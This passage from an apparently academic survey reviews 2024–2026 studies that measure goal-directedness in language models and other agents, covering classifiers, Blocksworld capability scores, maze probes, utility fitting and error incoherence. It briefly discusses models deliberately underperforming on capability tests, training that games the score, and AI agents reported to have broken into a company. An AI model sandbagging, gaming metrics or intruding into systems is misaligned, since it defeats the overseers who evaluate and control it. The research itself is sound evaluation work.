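Computing MEG requires a model of everything the system can affect, and nobody has one for a language model whose text reaches people and computers. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 measured quantities that are easier to compute. One trained classifiers to recognise policies and models produced by goal-directed training. Two gave language models a goal in a toy world, and two tested how consistent a model's answers are, without using an environment. Most needed little computation, so the main doubt is how closely the quantities they measured track goal-directedness.

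### A ratio of two probabilities

Xu and Rivera wanted a definition that is easier to compute than the existing ones. Their measure of the goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of the two probabilities described earlier, with every policy equally likely in the direct draw:

G(π) = P(π | drawn through a reward function) / P(π | drawn directly).

For example, an MDP with ten states and four actions has 4^10, or about a million, deterministic policies. If optimising a random reward function produces a particular policy one time in 100,000, that policy has a G of about 10. A G of 1 means that optimising a random reward function is as likely to produce the policy as picking a policy uniformly at random.

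Calculating G directly would require going through the possible reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate it with the classifier that tells the two kinds of policy apart. They train the classifier on equal numbers of each kind, so if it gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward function, Bayes' rule implies that G = p/(1 − p). For example, a policy with p = 0.9 has a G of 9.

This approximates the definition of Orseau and colleagues. G is the odds in favour of "agent" when both descriptions start out equally likely, and the blind draw replaces the device mixture. The classifier needs thousands of solved examples and takes the whole policy as input, whereas the method of Orseau and colleagues needs only a record of moves.

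Xu and Rivera also wanted to favour simple goals without computing Kolmogorov complexity. They count the states or transitions that carry a reward, and treat a reward function as simple if it has few of them (if it is sparse). This count is easy to compute, but it depends on how the states are described. For example, "stand on a white square" is a simple goal on a chessboard, but it rewards half the squares.

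### What the classifiers detected

For the main test, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states, four actions and deterministic transitions. Every state had at least one action that left the state unchanged. They computed optimal policies for half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the other half. The best single predictor of whether a policy was optimal or random was how often it stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from those it visited. Optimal policies stayed in the same state less often and could reach more states directly, which fits earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to seek power.

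The method worked less well elsewhere. With the same features, the classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse reward functions from policies for dense ones, which reward many transitions. In MDPs with random, unstructured transitions, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions, and no optimal policy turned up more than three times. If optimal policies really are spread evenly in such an environment, every policy has a G of 1, including one that pursues a single goal perfectly. (With a million possible policies, 10,000 draws are too few to rule out a mildly uneven spread.)

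They then used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Taxi has about 10^389 deterministic policies. They trained 50 policies on sparse reward functions and 50 on dense ones, and an ensemble of 40 classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. The experiment took about three hours on a laptop.

Two checks suggest that the classifiers had learned something other than goal-directedness. In one, Xu and Rivera altered policies trained on the real taxi task so that the taxi moved in about half of the states where it had stood still. The classifiers rated these damaged policies as more goal-directed than the originals. In the other, they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly changed. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers probably tracked how often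 a policy stays in one state, but called these tests inconclusive.

For language models, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems instead of drawing policies and reward functions. Some copies learned from every token of each text, which they treated as dense reward, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens, which they treated as sparse reward. They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activations and tested whether it could identify the kind of training in models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It ranked the three kinds in the right order, with accuracy above 70 per cent for the dense kind. It also classified a model trained on human preferences between whole answers as sparse, with about 66 per cent accuracy.

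This shows that some traces of a training method carry over from one set of problems to another, but it provides little evidence about goals. The expected loss on a randomly chosen token equals the average loss over all tokens of the text. The sparse and dense versions therefore train the model towards nearly the same objective and differ mainly in how noisy each update is. The classifier may have detected that noise. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have picked up features of the fine-tuning process, and they did not test it on other types of model. Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that the method assumes a link between sparse training and goal-directedness.

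### Performance measured against capability

A model can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

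GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the system's average return on the task, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R* is the best return a system with the same capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the system's capabilities.

A mouse that moves towards the cheese four times in five has an average return of 0.6, where moving randomly gives 0 and always moving towards it gives 1. If the mouse's nose always points the right way, its GD is 0.6. If its nose is right only four times in five and the mouse always follows it, its GD is 1. An experimenter could find out which by testing the nose separately. MEG can also distinguish these cases, but only if the observer already knows about the nose and includes it in the model of the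 environment.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and a model can measure a block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 per cent. In the first of four tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To estimate R*, the researchers first asked the same model to do nothing except find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation:

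1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual attempts at the tower.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from those the model made when it only had to measure.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

The average over 10,000 repetitions estimates R*. With four blocks, for example, two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose a model's measurement errors would reduce the 17 to 16.8, and its actual towers average 16.2. Its GD is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

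This takes almost no computation because the researchers write down by hand how the capabilities combine, so they don't have to search through the policies available to a system with those capabilities. However, the method works only for tasks that people can break into parts and test part by part.

The second task is to divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. This is NP-complete in general, but five blocks can be divided in only 15 ways. The researchers tested how many divisions a model could list, how accurately it evaluated them and how well it picked the best. The third task adds building the towers. One action in five has a random effect, and random excerpts from Wikipedia interrupt the model. The fourth task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

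### How eight models used their capabilities

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task, subtask and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that required measuring, although the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the other models fell clearly short.

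The main cause was too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a similar gap in construction. They carried out a given plan almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan.

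Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained these gaps. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one within a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its capabilities allowed.

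The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is modest, since all the tasks involve stacking or measuring blocks.

The score depends on the assumption that a model makes a full effort on the subtasks. If it is as careless on the subtasks as on the full task, the researchers underestimate its capabilities and it looks fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. This is plausible for these models, but the assumption would fail for a model that deliberately did badly on capability tests. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise a lack of planning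 ability looks like a lack of effort. In the transcripts, the models nearly always had the right approach, but for the two-tower tasks the researchers had to hint that the first idea might not be the best.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that accounting for capability could in theory handle cases such as a stone that supposedly craves cheese. A stone that cannot move does equally well under every policy, so R* equals R₀ and the formula gives no score because it divides by zero. This seems right for a system that has no way to show what it wants.

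GD covers only the goal in the prompt. A model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short, and pursuing that goal would lower its score. Applying the method to hidden goals would require a guess at the goal and a task that breaks into parts, and neither is available when the goal is unknown. The results are for models that are now more than a year old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's responses and could not be tested systematically.

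### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a model's moves with the optimal moves found by a standard search algorithm. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in square mazes 7 to 15 cells wide. The model received the whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the model ten times in each.

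The model made an optimal move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest. Wall density had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 100 per cent in open grids to 67 per cent in the densest mazes. The agent model of Orseau and colleagues uses counts of this kind, predicting a system's record from how many of its moves were best for a goal. The maze researchers set the goal themselves, so they did not need a list of goals.

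They also reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start and the goal, none of which should matter to a system pursuing the goal. These changes did not significantly affect the model's performance. However, keys it did not need distracted it. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

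The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, since the model averaged 97 per cent in the mazes with a useless key and no door. The changes to the mazes are a small version of the interventions that Kenton and colleagues require, and they were made with new prompts, without retraining. They test whether the model responds to features of the maze, but not whether it would adapt if its moves had different effects.

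### What the probes add

A wrong move may still be goal-directed if the model's internal map of the maze is inaccurate. To recover this map, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell is a wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position. The best probes were right about 70 per cent of the time. Their maps were blurred, often with several cells around the goal's true position marked as the goal.

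The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps and compared them with the model's actual moves. The last column of the table gives the share of moves that were wrong in the true maze but right on the decoded map.

| Width of maze | Moves that were best in the true maze | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
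| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The researchers conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The last column probably overstates how many. Two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a map with the goal in a random wrong place would also make many wrong moves look right. The true maze also predicts the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map does at every size, which would be surprising if the decoded map accurately captured the model's picture of the maze. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps explained more moves than the true maze did, but extra candidates also make it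 easier for a move to count as right.

Other probes tested for plans. A probe predicted the first move correctly 42 per cent of the time from activations just before the model began to reason, and 66 per cent of the time from activations just after it had finished. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Probes on the earlier activations were better at predicting longer sequences, but they got all of the first five moves right in only 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about several moves ahead.

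Whether the model uses this information is less clear. Its moves changed only when activations in all layers at once were replaced with those from a maze where the goal or the model was elsewhere, at the tokens that describe the maze or just before the answer. Replacing the activations of a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes therefore add evidence about what the model represents, but they do not yet show that these representations guide its choices. They also require access to the model's activations and a labelled map of every maze, in addition to the optimal policy.

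The researchers kept the mazes small because the model made more mistakes as the mazes grew, and it is hard to tell whether a mistake reflects a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. Computing time was not the constraint, since a search algorithm can solve much larger mazes in an instant. The researchers gave up on partially visible mazes for the same reason. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and returned to known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, kept backtracking needlessly. Full visibility also let them compute optimal moves by standard methods, without the much harder planning that a POMDP requires.

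These mazes would be a good setting for computing MEG for a language model. With 225 cells and four moves, one step of the calculation takes at most about 200,000 operations, and the recorded runs already provide estimates of the model's policy. The result would measure how well the goal predicts the model's moves. Unlike a count of optimal moves, it would reflect whether the model makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

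### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models for their preferences without using an environment. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between two descriptions at a time, in both orders and over repeated samples. The descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm selected the most informative ones.

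They then fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that were not used for the fit, the more coherent the preferences are.

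The fit improved with model size. Larger models were also more often transitive, meaning that if they preferred x to y and y to z, they also preferred x to z. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if choices were made by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

A system can show this kind of coherence without having a goal. A program that always chooses whichever description comes first alphabetically has transitive preferences, and a utility function fits its choices exactly. The triviality problem therefore applies to rankings of sentences as well as to policies.

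Some of their further tests are harder for such a program to pass. In one, the models compared gambles as well as certain outcomes. Larger models gave a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Another test used 20 small scenarios in which each of two situations could lead to a good or a bad result. The values that larger models gave the situations more closely matched the results they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models' knowledge of cause and effect plays a part.

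The tests still do not measure action. A model can rank two states of the world consistently and do nothing to bring either about. Mazeika and colleagues come closest to testing for action with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But naming a painting is another stated preference. It requires no planning, persistence or response to obstacles, and Everitt and colleagues found that models fell short in such areas.

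The fitted utilities could provide the candidate goal that another measure, MEG, needs. When the goal is unknown, searching for one takes the most computation. An observer could instead take the utilities fitted from a few thousand questions and test whether they predict what the model does in an environment. The observer would still have to solve the environment, but for one utility function instead of a whole class.

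### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Mazeika and colleagues look for consistency in what models prefer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for it in what models get wrong. They ask whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. To find out, they give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

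error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose answers are right on average but scatter widely scores close to 1.

The example of the mice shows how this differs from goal-directedness. The figures below are based on squared error (the Brier score, one of three versions Hägele and colleagues tried), with the move towards the cheese as the right answer.

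| Mouse | Error-incoherence | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese four times in five | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

When a system picks one of two possible answers, its error-incoherence on a question is the share of its answers that are correct. The mouse that usually seeks the cheese has the most incoherent errors because it errs only occasionally. The mouse that always goes left gets the same score as the one that flees from cheese, although only the second shows a goal that concerns cheese. Error-incoherence describes a system's errors and doesn't measure what its other behaviour aims at.

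Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming problems and questions about how an AI should behave, for example when people want to switch it off. In every case, errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was more incoherent even though both halves were about equally accurate, so differences in accuracy do not explain the result.

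The effect of size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because those preferences were measured by having models choose between two short descriptions. That is an easy task with a one-letter answer, and Hägele and colleagues find that incoherence grows mainly when a model has to reason for a long time.

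Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure supports this only in part. A model that has learned a false fact gives the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias although no goal is involved. Conversely, a model might adopt a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it competently throughout. Its errors would then differ across runs and count as variance, although each run would be strongly goal-directed. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the steps within a run, but for most tasks they score only the result.

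The measure requires a right answer for each task but no model of an environment and no list of goals. Computing it takes 30 runs of the model. Neither this measure nor the utility fit approximates any of the formal definitions, because both leave out how actions bring about outcomes. They test for regularities that a goal-directed system might show, but that simpler systems can show too.

### Judging motives after an incident

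People also have to attribute goals to AI systems outside the laboratory. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on its investigation of AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face, and judged what had motivated them. To compare two possible motives for such an attack using MEG, an investigator would have to work out how well other courses of action in the same computer networks would have served each motive.

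## Whether tractability will decide which definitions are used

Researchers have applied most of the formal definitions only to small grids or to examples on paper. The table lists what each definition needs, the obstacles to computing it, and the largest setting in which anyone has applied it.

| Definition | What it needs | Main obstacle | Largest setting so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter | a policy to run, a reference machine | uncomputable, but sampling approximates it | 10,000 sampled environments per test |
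| Goal-directed intelligence, Kosoy | the whole policy, a reference machine | uncomputable, and a large value has no proof | none |
| Agent or device, universal form, Orseau and colleagues | a record, an environment, a reference machine | uncomputable | none |
| Agent or device, with short lists, Orseau and colleagues | a record, a map, a list of goals | cost grows with the number of goals | a small grid with four goals |
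| Optimization power, Yudkowsky | an outcome, a ranking, the outcome distribution | each extra bit doubles the cost of plain sampling | worked examples |
| Optimizing system, Flint | behaviour from many starting points | no sample covers every starting point | worked examples |
| Adaptive agent, Kenton and colleagues | the power to change mechanisms and retrain | exponentially many experiments | worked examples |
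| Machine that solves a POMDP, Biehl and Virgo | internal states, a proposed POMDP | no program can check every case | one worked example |
| MEG, MacDermott and colleagues | an environment to run other policies in, target variables | cost of planning | a 4 by 10 grid |
| Ratio of two probabilities, Xu and Rivera | solved examples, a distribution of reward functions | too many reward functions to go through | 500 states, and a loose analogue in LLaMA-2-7B |
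| Use of capabilities, Everitt and colleagues | a stated goal, a task that people can split into parts | splitting the task by hand | eight language models, up to five blocks |
| Share of best moves, the maze study | a stated goal, the best moves | telling inability from lack of effort | GPT-OSS-20B, 15 by 15 mazes |
| Consistency of preferences, Mazeika and colleagues | answers to paired questions | leaves out action | 23 language models |
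| Consistency of errors, Hägele and colleagues | right answers, 30 runs per task | leaves out what the behaviour aims at | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 |

Only the studies in the last five rows involve language models, and none of those studies applied any of the nine definitions in the rows above to a language model.

### An argument from cost to meaning

This pattern suggests an argument about how the word "goal-directed" will come to be used:

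1. People who evaluate a system can use only what they can compute with the access they have.
2. For large models, this leaves only proxies, quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure.
3. A measure in regular use comes to stand for the concept itself.

Therefore cost, and not merit, will settle what "goal-directed" means in practice.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes slightly too far. Several proxies are tractable and measure different things, so tractability can rule out definitions without determining which of the remaining ones are used. The premises also need qualifying.

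### Ideals that nobody can compute

A definition can be useful without being computable. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, but the ideas behind it led to minimum description length, a method for choosing between statistical models that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The method picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help. The statistician chooses in advance which hypotheses to consider and how to encode them, which removes the search through all programs.

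Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese in 80 of 100 rounds. Recording its moves as if they were tosses of a fair coin takes 100 bits. Stating the 80 per cent proportion precisely enough takes about 3 bits, and recording the moves with a code designed for that proportion takes another 72. The second description is 25 bits shorter, so the method selects it.

Orseau and colleagues took a similar step when they replaced all programs with 24 contexts and four goals. Nobody could run their universal form, but it gave the comparison its structure. The runnable form is still a separate definition that required its own choices, and no theorem bounds how far its posterior is from the universal one.

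The precedent has limits. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a close relative of Rissanen's method in 1968, starting from Bayesian statistics rather than Kolmogorov complexity, so the uncomputable ideal was helpful but not necessary. Statisticians can also test a chosen model by how well it predicts new data. A goal-based model can pass the same test on new actions, but people disagree about whether that makes the system goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish because definitions vary. They judged their classifiers by loss and by performance on other datasets.

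### When a bound is enough

An evaluator who wants a warning may not need the exact score. If the threshold for concern is a MEG of 20 nats, the lower bound of 34.3 nats from the search in CliffWorld is enough, even though the exact score is at least 37.8.

The bounds for other definitions support different conclusions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can far more easily show that a system adapts than show that it never does. With Kosoy's measure, by contrast, a short program proves that a policy's g is low, but no practical method can prove that a large network's g is high. For optimization power, a sample that misses successes can cause a false alarm.

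An intractable definition can therefore still be useful for one kind of decision. Someone deciding whether to investigate a system further can use a lower bound on MEG, but certifying that the system pursues no goal of a certain kind requires an upper bound, which the published search for unknown goals does not provide.

### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

What an evaluator can compute also depends on their access to the model and how it was trained. Mazeika and colleagues, Hägele and colleagues, and Everitt and colleagues needed only a model's responses. Probes and some methods for estimating rare outputs need the model's weights or activations. Kenton and colleagues' experiments may require retraining, which is realistic only for someone who has the training code and data.

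Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning in simulated environments also have much of what MEG requires. They can run other policies in those environments, including a second network trained to pursue a suspected goal. The resulting measurement would be approximate and apply only to those environments, but it would be closer to the definition than a questionnaire about preferences.

The premise that only proxies remain is therefore too strong for restricted settings. A maze is small enough for an exact calculation even if the system in it is a large language model, because the calculation only has to cover the maze, not the network. The premise is much harder to dispute for a model that writes to people and operates computers, because even its developer has no environment in which to rerun everything the model's actions affect.

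Faster computers would make these measures only somewhat easier to apply. With a thousand times more computing power, plain sampling could measure about ten more bits of optimization power, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure could include nine or ten more binary variables. Soft value iteration could handle about 32 times as many states if every state can lead to every other. More computing power would not help where the outcome distribution is missing or where researchers lack permission to intervene in a company's network.

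### When a number replaces a concept

The third premise is a prediction about people, and psychology offers some support for it. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Goal-directedness could likewise come to mean whatever a standard score measures, if laboratories or regulators adopted one.

Xu and Rivera make a small shift of this kind. They call their model a general guideline rather than a strict formula and relax it as the systems become larger. For language models, they replace sparse reward with training on few tokens, but they still call the result a goal-directedness classifier. They acknowledge that looser assumptions make the computation easier and increase the risk of confounding. A reader who sees only the final accuracy could easily miss how much the meaning of "goal-directedness" has changed.

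The shift would matter more if a score became a training target. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use their measure as a training metric, to increase a model's autonomy or to monitor it. But training could raise the score without improving performance. In the earlier example, a model with a score of 0.67 built towers of 16.2 centimetres, when its estimated capabilities allowed 16.8. If the model became so careless when measuring single blocks that this estimate fell to 16.2, its score would rise to 1, although its towers would be no taller.

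No measure yet has the authority to define goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to these agents. Researchers also frequently criticise one another's measures, which makes it harder for any one measure to become the accepted definition unnoticed.

### Checking a proxy against an exact score

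A proxy does less harm if its users know where it fails. They can find out by comparing it with an exact measure in an environment small enough to compute both.

Nobody appears to have published such a check for goal-directedness. The maze researchers came closest, because they computed the optimal policy for each maze. They counted optimal moves and measured how far the model's distribution of moves was from the optimal one, but they did not compute MEG or the probability that the model is an agent. Everitt and colleagues compared their score with two other measures of persistence, the number of times a model rebuilds a falling tower and the number of measurements it takes of a block. Neither of these two is exact, and they note that a model can repeat a measurement simply because it is stuck in a loop.

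A small example shows what a check could reveal. Suppose a mouse makes one move per round. In half of the rounds, the right move earns 1 crumb, and in the other half it earns 10. The wrong move earns nothing, and the mouse can see which kind of round it is. The table compares four mice by two easily computed measures and by their exact MEG for getting crumbs. The gain over chance is how far the mouse's average return exceeds that of random moves, as a fraction of the largest possible excess.

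| Right moves for 1 crumb | Right moves for 10 crumbs | Right moves overall | Gain over chance | Exact MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.00 | 0.69 |

The first three mice make the same number of right moves, but their MEG differs by a factor of up to 15. The second mouse errs only when little is at stake, as a maximum entropy policy predicts, while the third errs only when a lot is at stake. The gain over chance ranks these three mice in the same order as MEG, so it is the better proxy for them. It fails for the fourth mouse, which consistently avoids crumbs and therefore gets the highest MEG.

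A fuller test could use Xu and Rivera's random MDPs with ten states and four actions. It should include many kinds of policy, such as optimal policies and policies that err at a fixed rate, plan only three moves ahead or follow a simple habit. The researchers would calculate an exact score and a proxy score for each policy, then compare the two rankings. They should set some kinds of policy aside until they have finished adjusting the proxy, because a proxy can do well on the policies used to adjust it but fail on others.

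This would take little computation. One backward step takes 400 operations, so 100 steps for each of 100 values of the rationality parameter take four million. Scoring 10,000 policies takes 40 billion operations, which a laptop can do in minutes. The test could also cover unknown goals exactly. The published search can get stuck because it represents the utility function with a neural network, but if each state has its own adjustable value, the accuracy has a single peak.

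Agreement in a ten-state environment would not guarantee agreement in a language model. Repeating the test with 100 and 1,000 states would show whether the proxy gets worse as environments grow. In the work on rare outputs, some methods were least reliable for the rarest tokens, which is a reason to expect the proxy to be less reliable in extreme cases.

### Whether to define first or compute first

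Some researchers would rather not consider tractability yet. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed first defining goal-directedness in terms of everything a system would do in every environment, assuming unlimited computing power, and then finding out how to infer that property from the system's internal structure. He reasoned that researchers cannot approximate a property well until they know which property they are looking for.

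Shimi's own attempt assigns four numbers to each candidate goal, which is a set of states to reach in each environment. One reflects the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal, which has to be lower than that of the system's policy. Another measures how often the system reaches the goal from starting points where this is possible, with a correction for goals that random behaviour also reaches. The third measures efficiency, which is 36/66, or 0.55, for the triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough. The last measures how well a policy trained for the goal explains the system's actions, and Shimi compares it with how well a simple mechanical model predicts them.

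A commenter objected that the formulas were arbitrary, using the explanation measure as an example. That measure defines deviation as the gap in value between the best action and the action taken, divided by the value of the best action. If these values are 1 and 0.5, the deviation is 0.5. Adding 9 to every value leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the deviation to 0.05. The commenter argued that a formula with such unexplained choices is itself only a proxy and will fail as proxies do. Shimi agreed that he had not shown that his numbers capture everything relevant, but thought they gave later research something concrete to examine.

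This objection matters for the argument from tractability because it shows that a definition can be uncomputable and still be only a proxy. Ignoring tractability does not make a definition more faithful to the concept. MEG does better on this point, since adding a constant to the utilities does not change its value, and it is also easier to compute.

By contrast, MacDermott et al. and Xu and Rivera argue for definitions that people can compute in practice. Xu and Rivera want to find out whether real AI systems might pursue dangerous goals, and consider the most rigorous definitions too difficult to compute for that purpose. MacDermott et al. hope a measure will help companies and researchers track how goal-directed their systems are. They accept that examining a network's internal algorithms might eventually work better, but consider behavioural methods more tractable for now. They also plan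 to combine the two by applying MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

Running a definition can expose problems that are hard to see in the formula. The CliffWorld experiment showed how sharply MEG for the true reward falls when an agent makes a small, fixed proportion of its moves at random. But it is risky to run a measure before settling what it should detect. Xu and Rivera's classifiers, for example, rated damaged taxi policies above the originals. It is best to combine settling what a measure should detect with running it, using small experiments to test a definition before anyone relies on a substitute that is easier to compute.

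A definition's merit may also depend on its purpose. Shimi wanted to test definitions first against philosophical intuitions and then against arguments about AI risk. Another researcher worried that the first test might eliminate definitions that work well for the second. Shimi replied that he would accept a definition that gave up some intuitions if it served the arguments about risk. If merit does depend on purpose, tractability is sometimes part of a definition's merit. An auditor who has a week to examine a model has good reason, which a philosopher lacks, to prefer a measure that takes a day.

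### What unlimited computing would leave open

A machine that could instantly answer any mathematical question, including uncomputable ones, would remove most of the computational obstacles in the first table, but the evaluator would still have to decide what to ask it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices made before the measurement. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice:

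- **Boundary.** A person using a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary can enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables the model contains, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
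- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Some further principle has to decide whether this goal is meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but it always gives the same response to the same input. It is adaptive or not depending on which changes in behaviour count.

The argument fits the definitions in the table well. Universal intelligence needs a reference machine, optimization power needs a baseline, and MEG needs target variables. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* likewise holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure because it depends on a framework.

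Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. They call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples require. An engineer who wants to know whether a recommender system influences its users has a good reason to choose the users' opinions as the target variable. That choice is not arbitrary just because someone else may have a different question.

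They also suggest choosing a frame by how well it predicts or explains a system. For MEG, the frame that predicts best would be the trivial one, with the system's own actions as the target, so prediction alone would not be enough. A penalty for complicated goals could exclude that frame, but the most general such penalty is based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Choosing a frame without the imaginary machine therefore still raises a problem of computation.

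With more computing power, an evaluator could also test how much the choice of frame matters by calculating a score for many reasonable frames and reporting the range. If the score were high for nearly all of them, having to choose one would be much less of a problem. But even twenty candidate target variables have more than a million possible combinations, and each may require solving the environment many times, so few evaluators could try them all.

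Tractability and the choice of frame therefore both affect which definitions are used. Tractability limits which calculations people can carry out, while the frame determines what those calculations are about. Tractability can also influence the choice of frame, since small, fully visible environments with a goal written in the prompt are easy to work with. Goals that nobody wrote down, pursued in environments that nobody has modelled, are harder to work with and often more worrying.

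### Cheap and expensive measures of different things

Many of the definitions are exact measures of different quantities. The argument from tractability is based on the assumption that they are rival estimates of a single quantity, so that choosing one that is easier to compute means accepting less accuracy.

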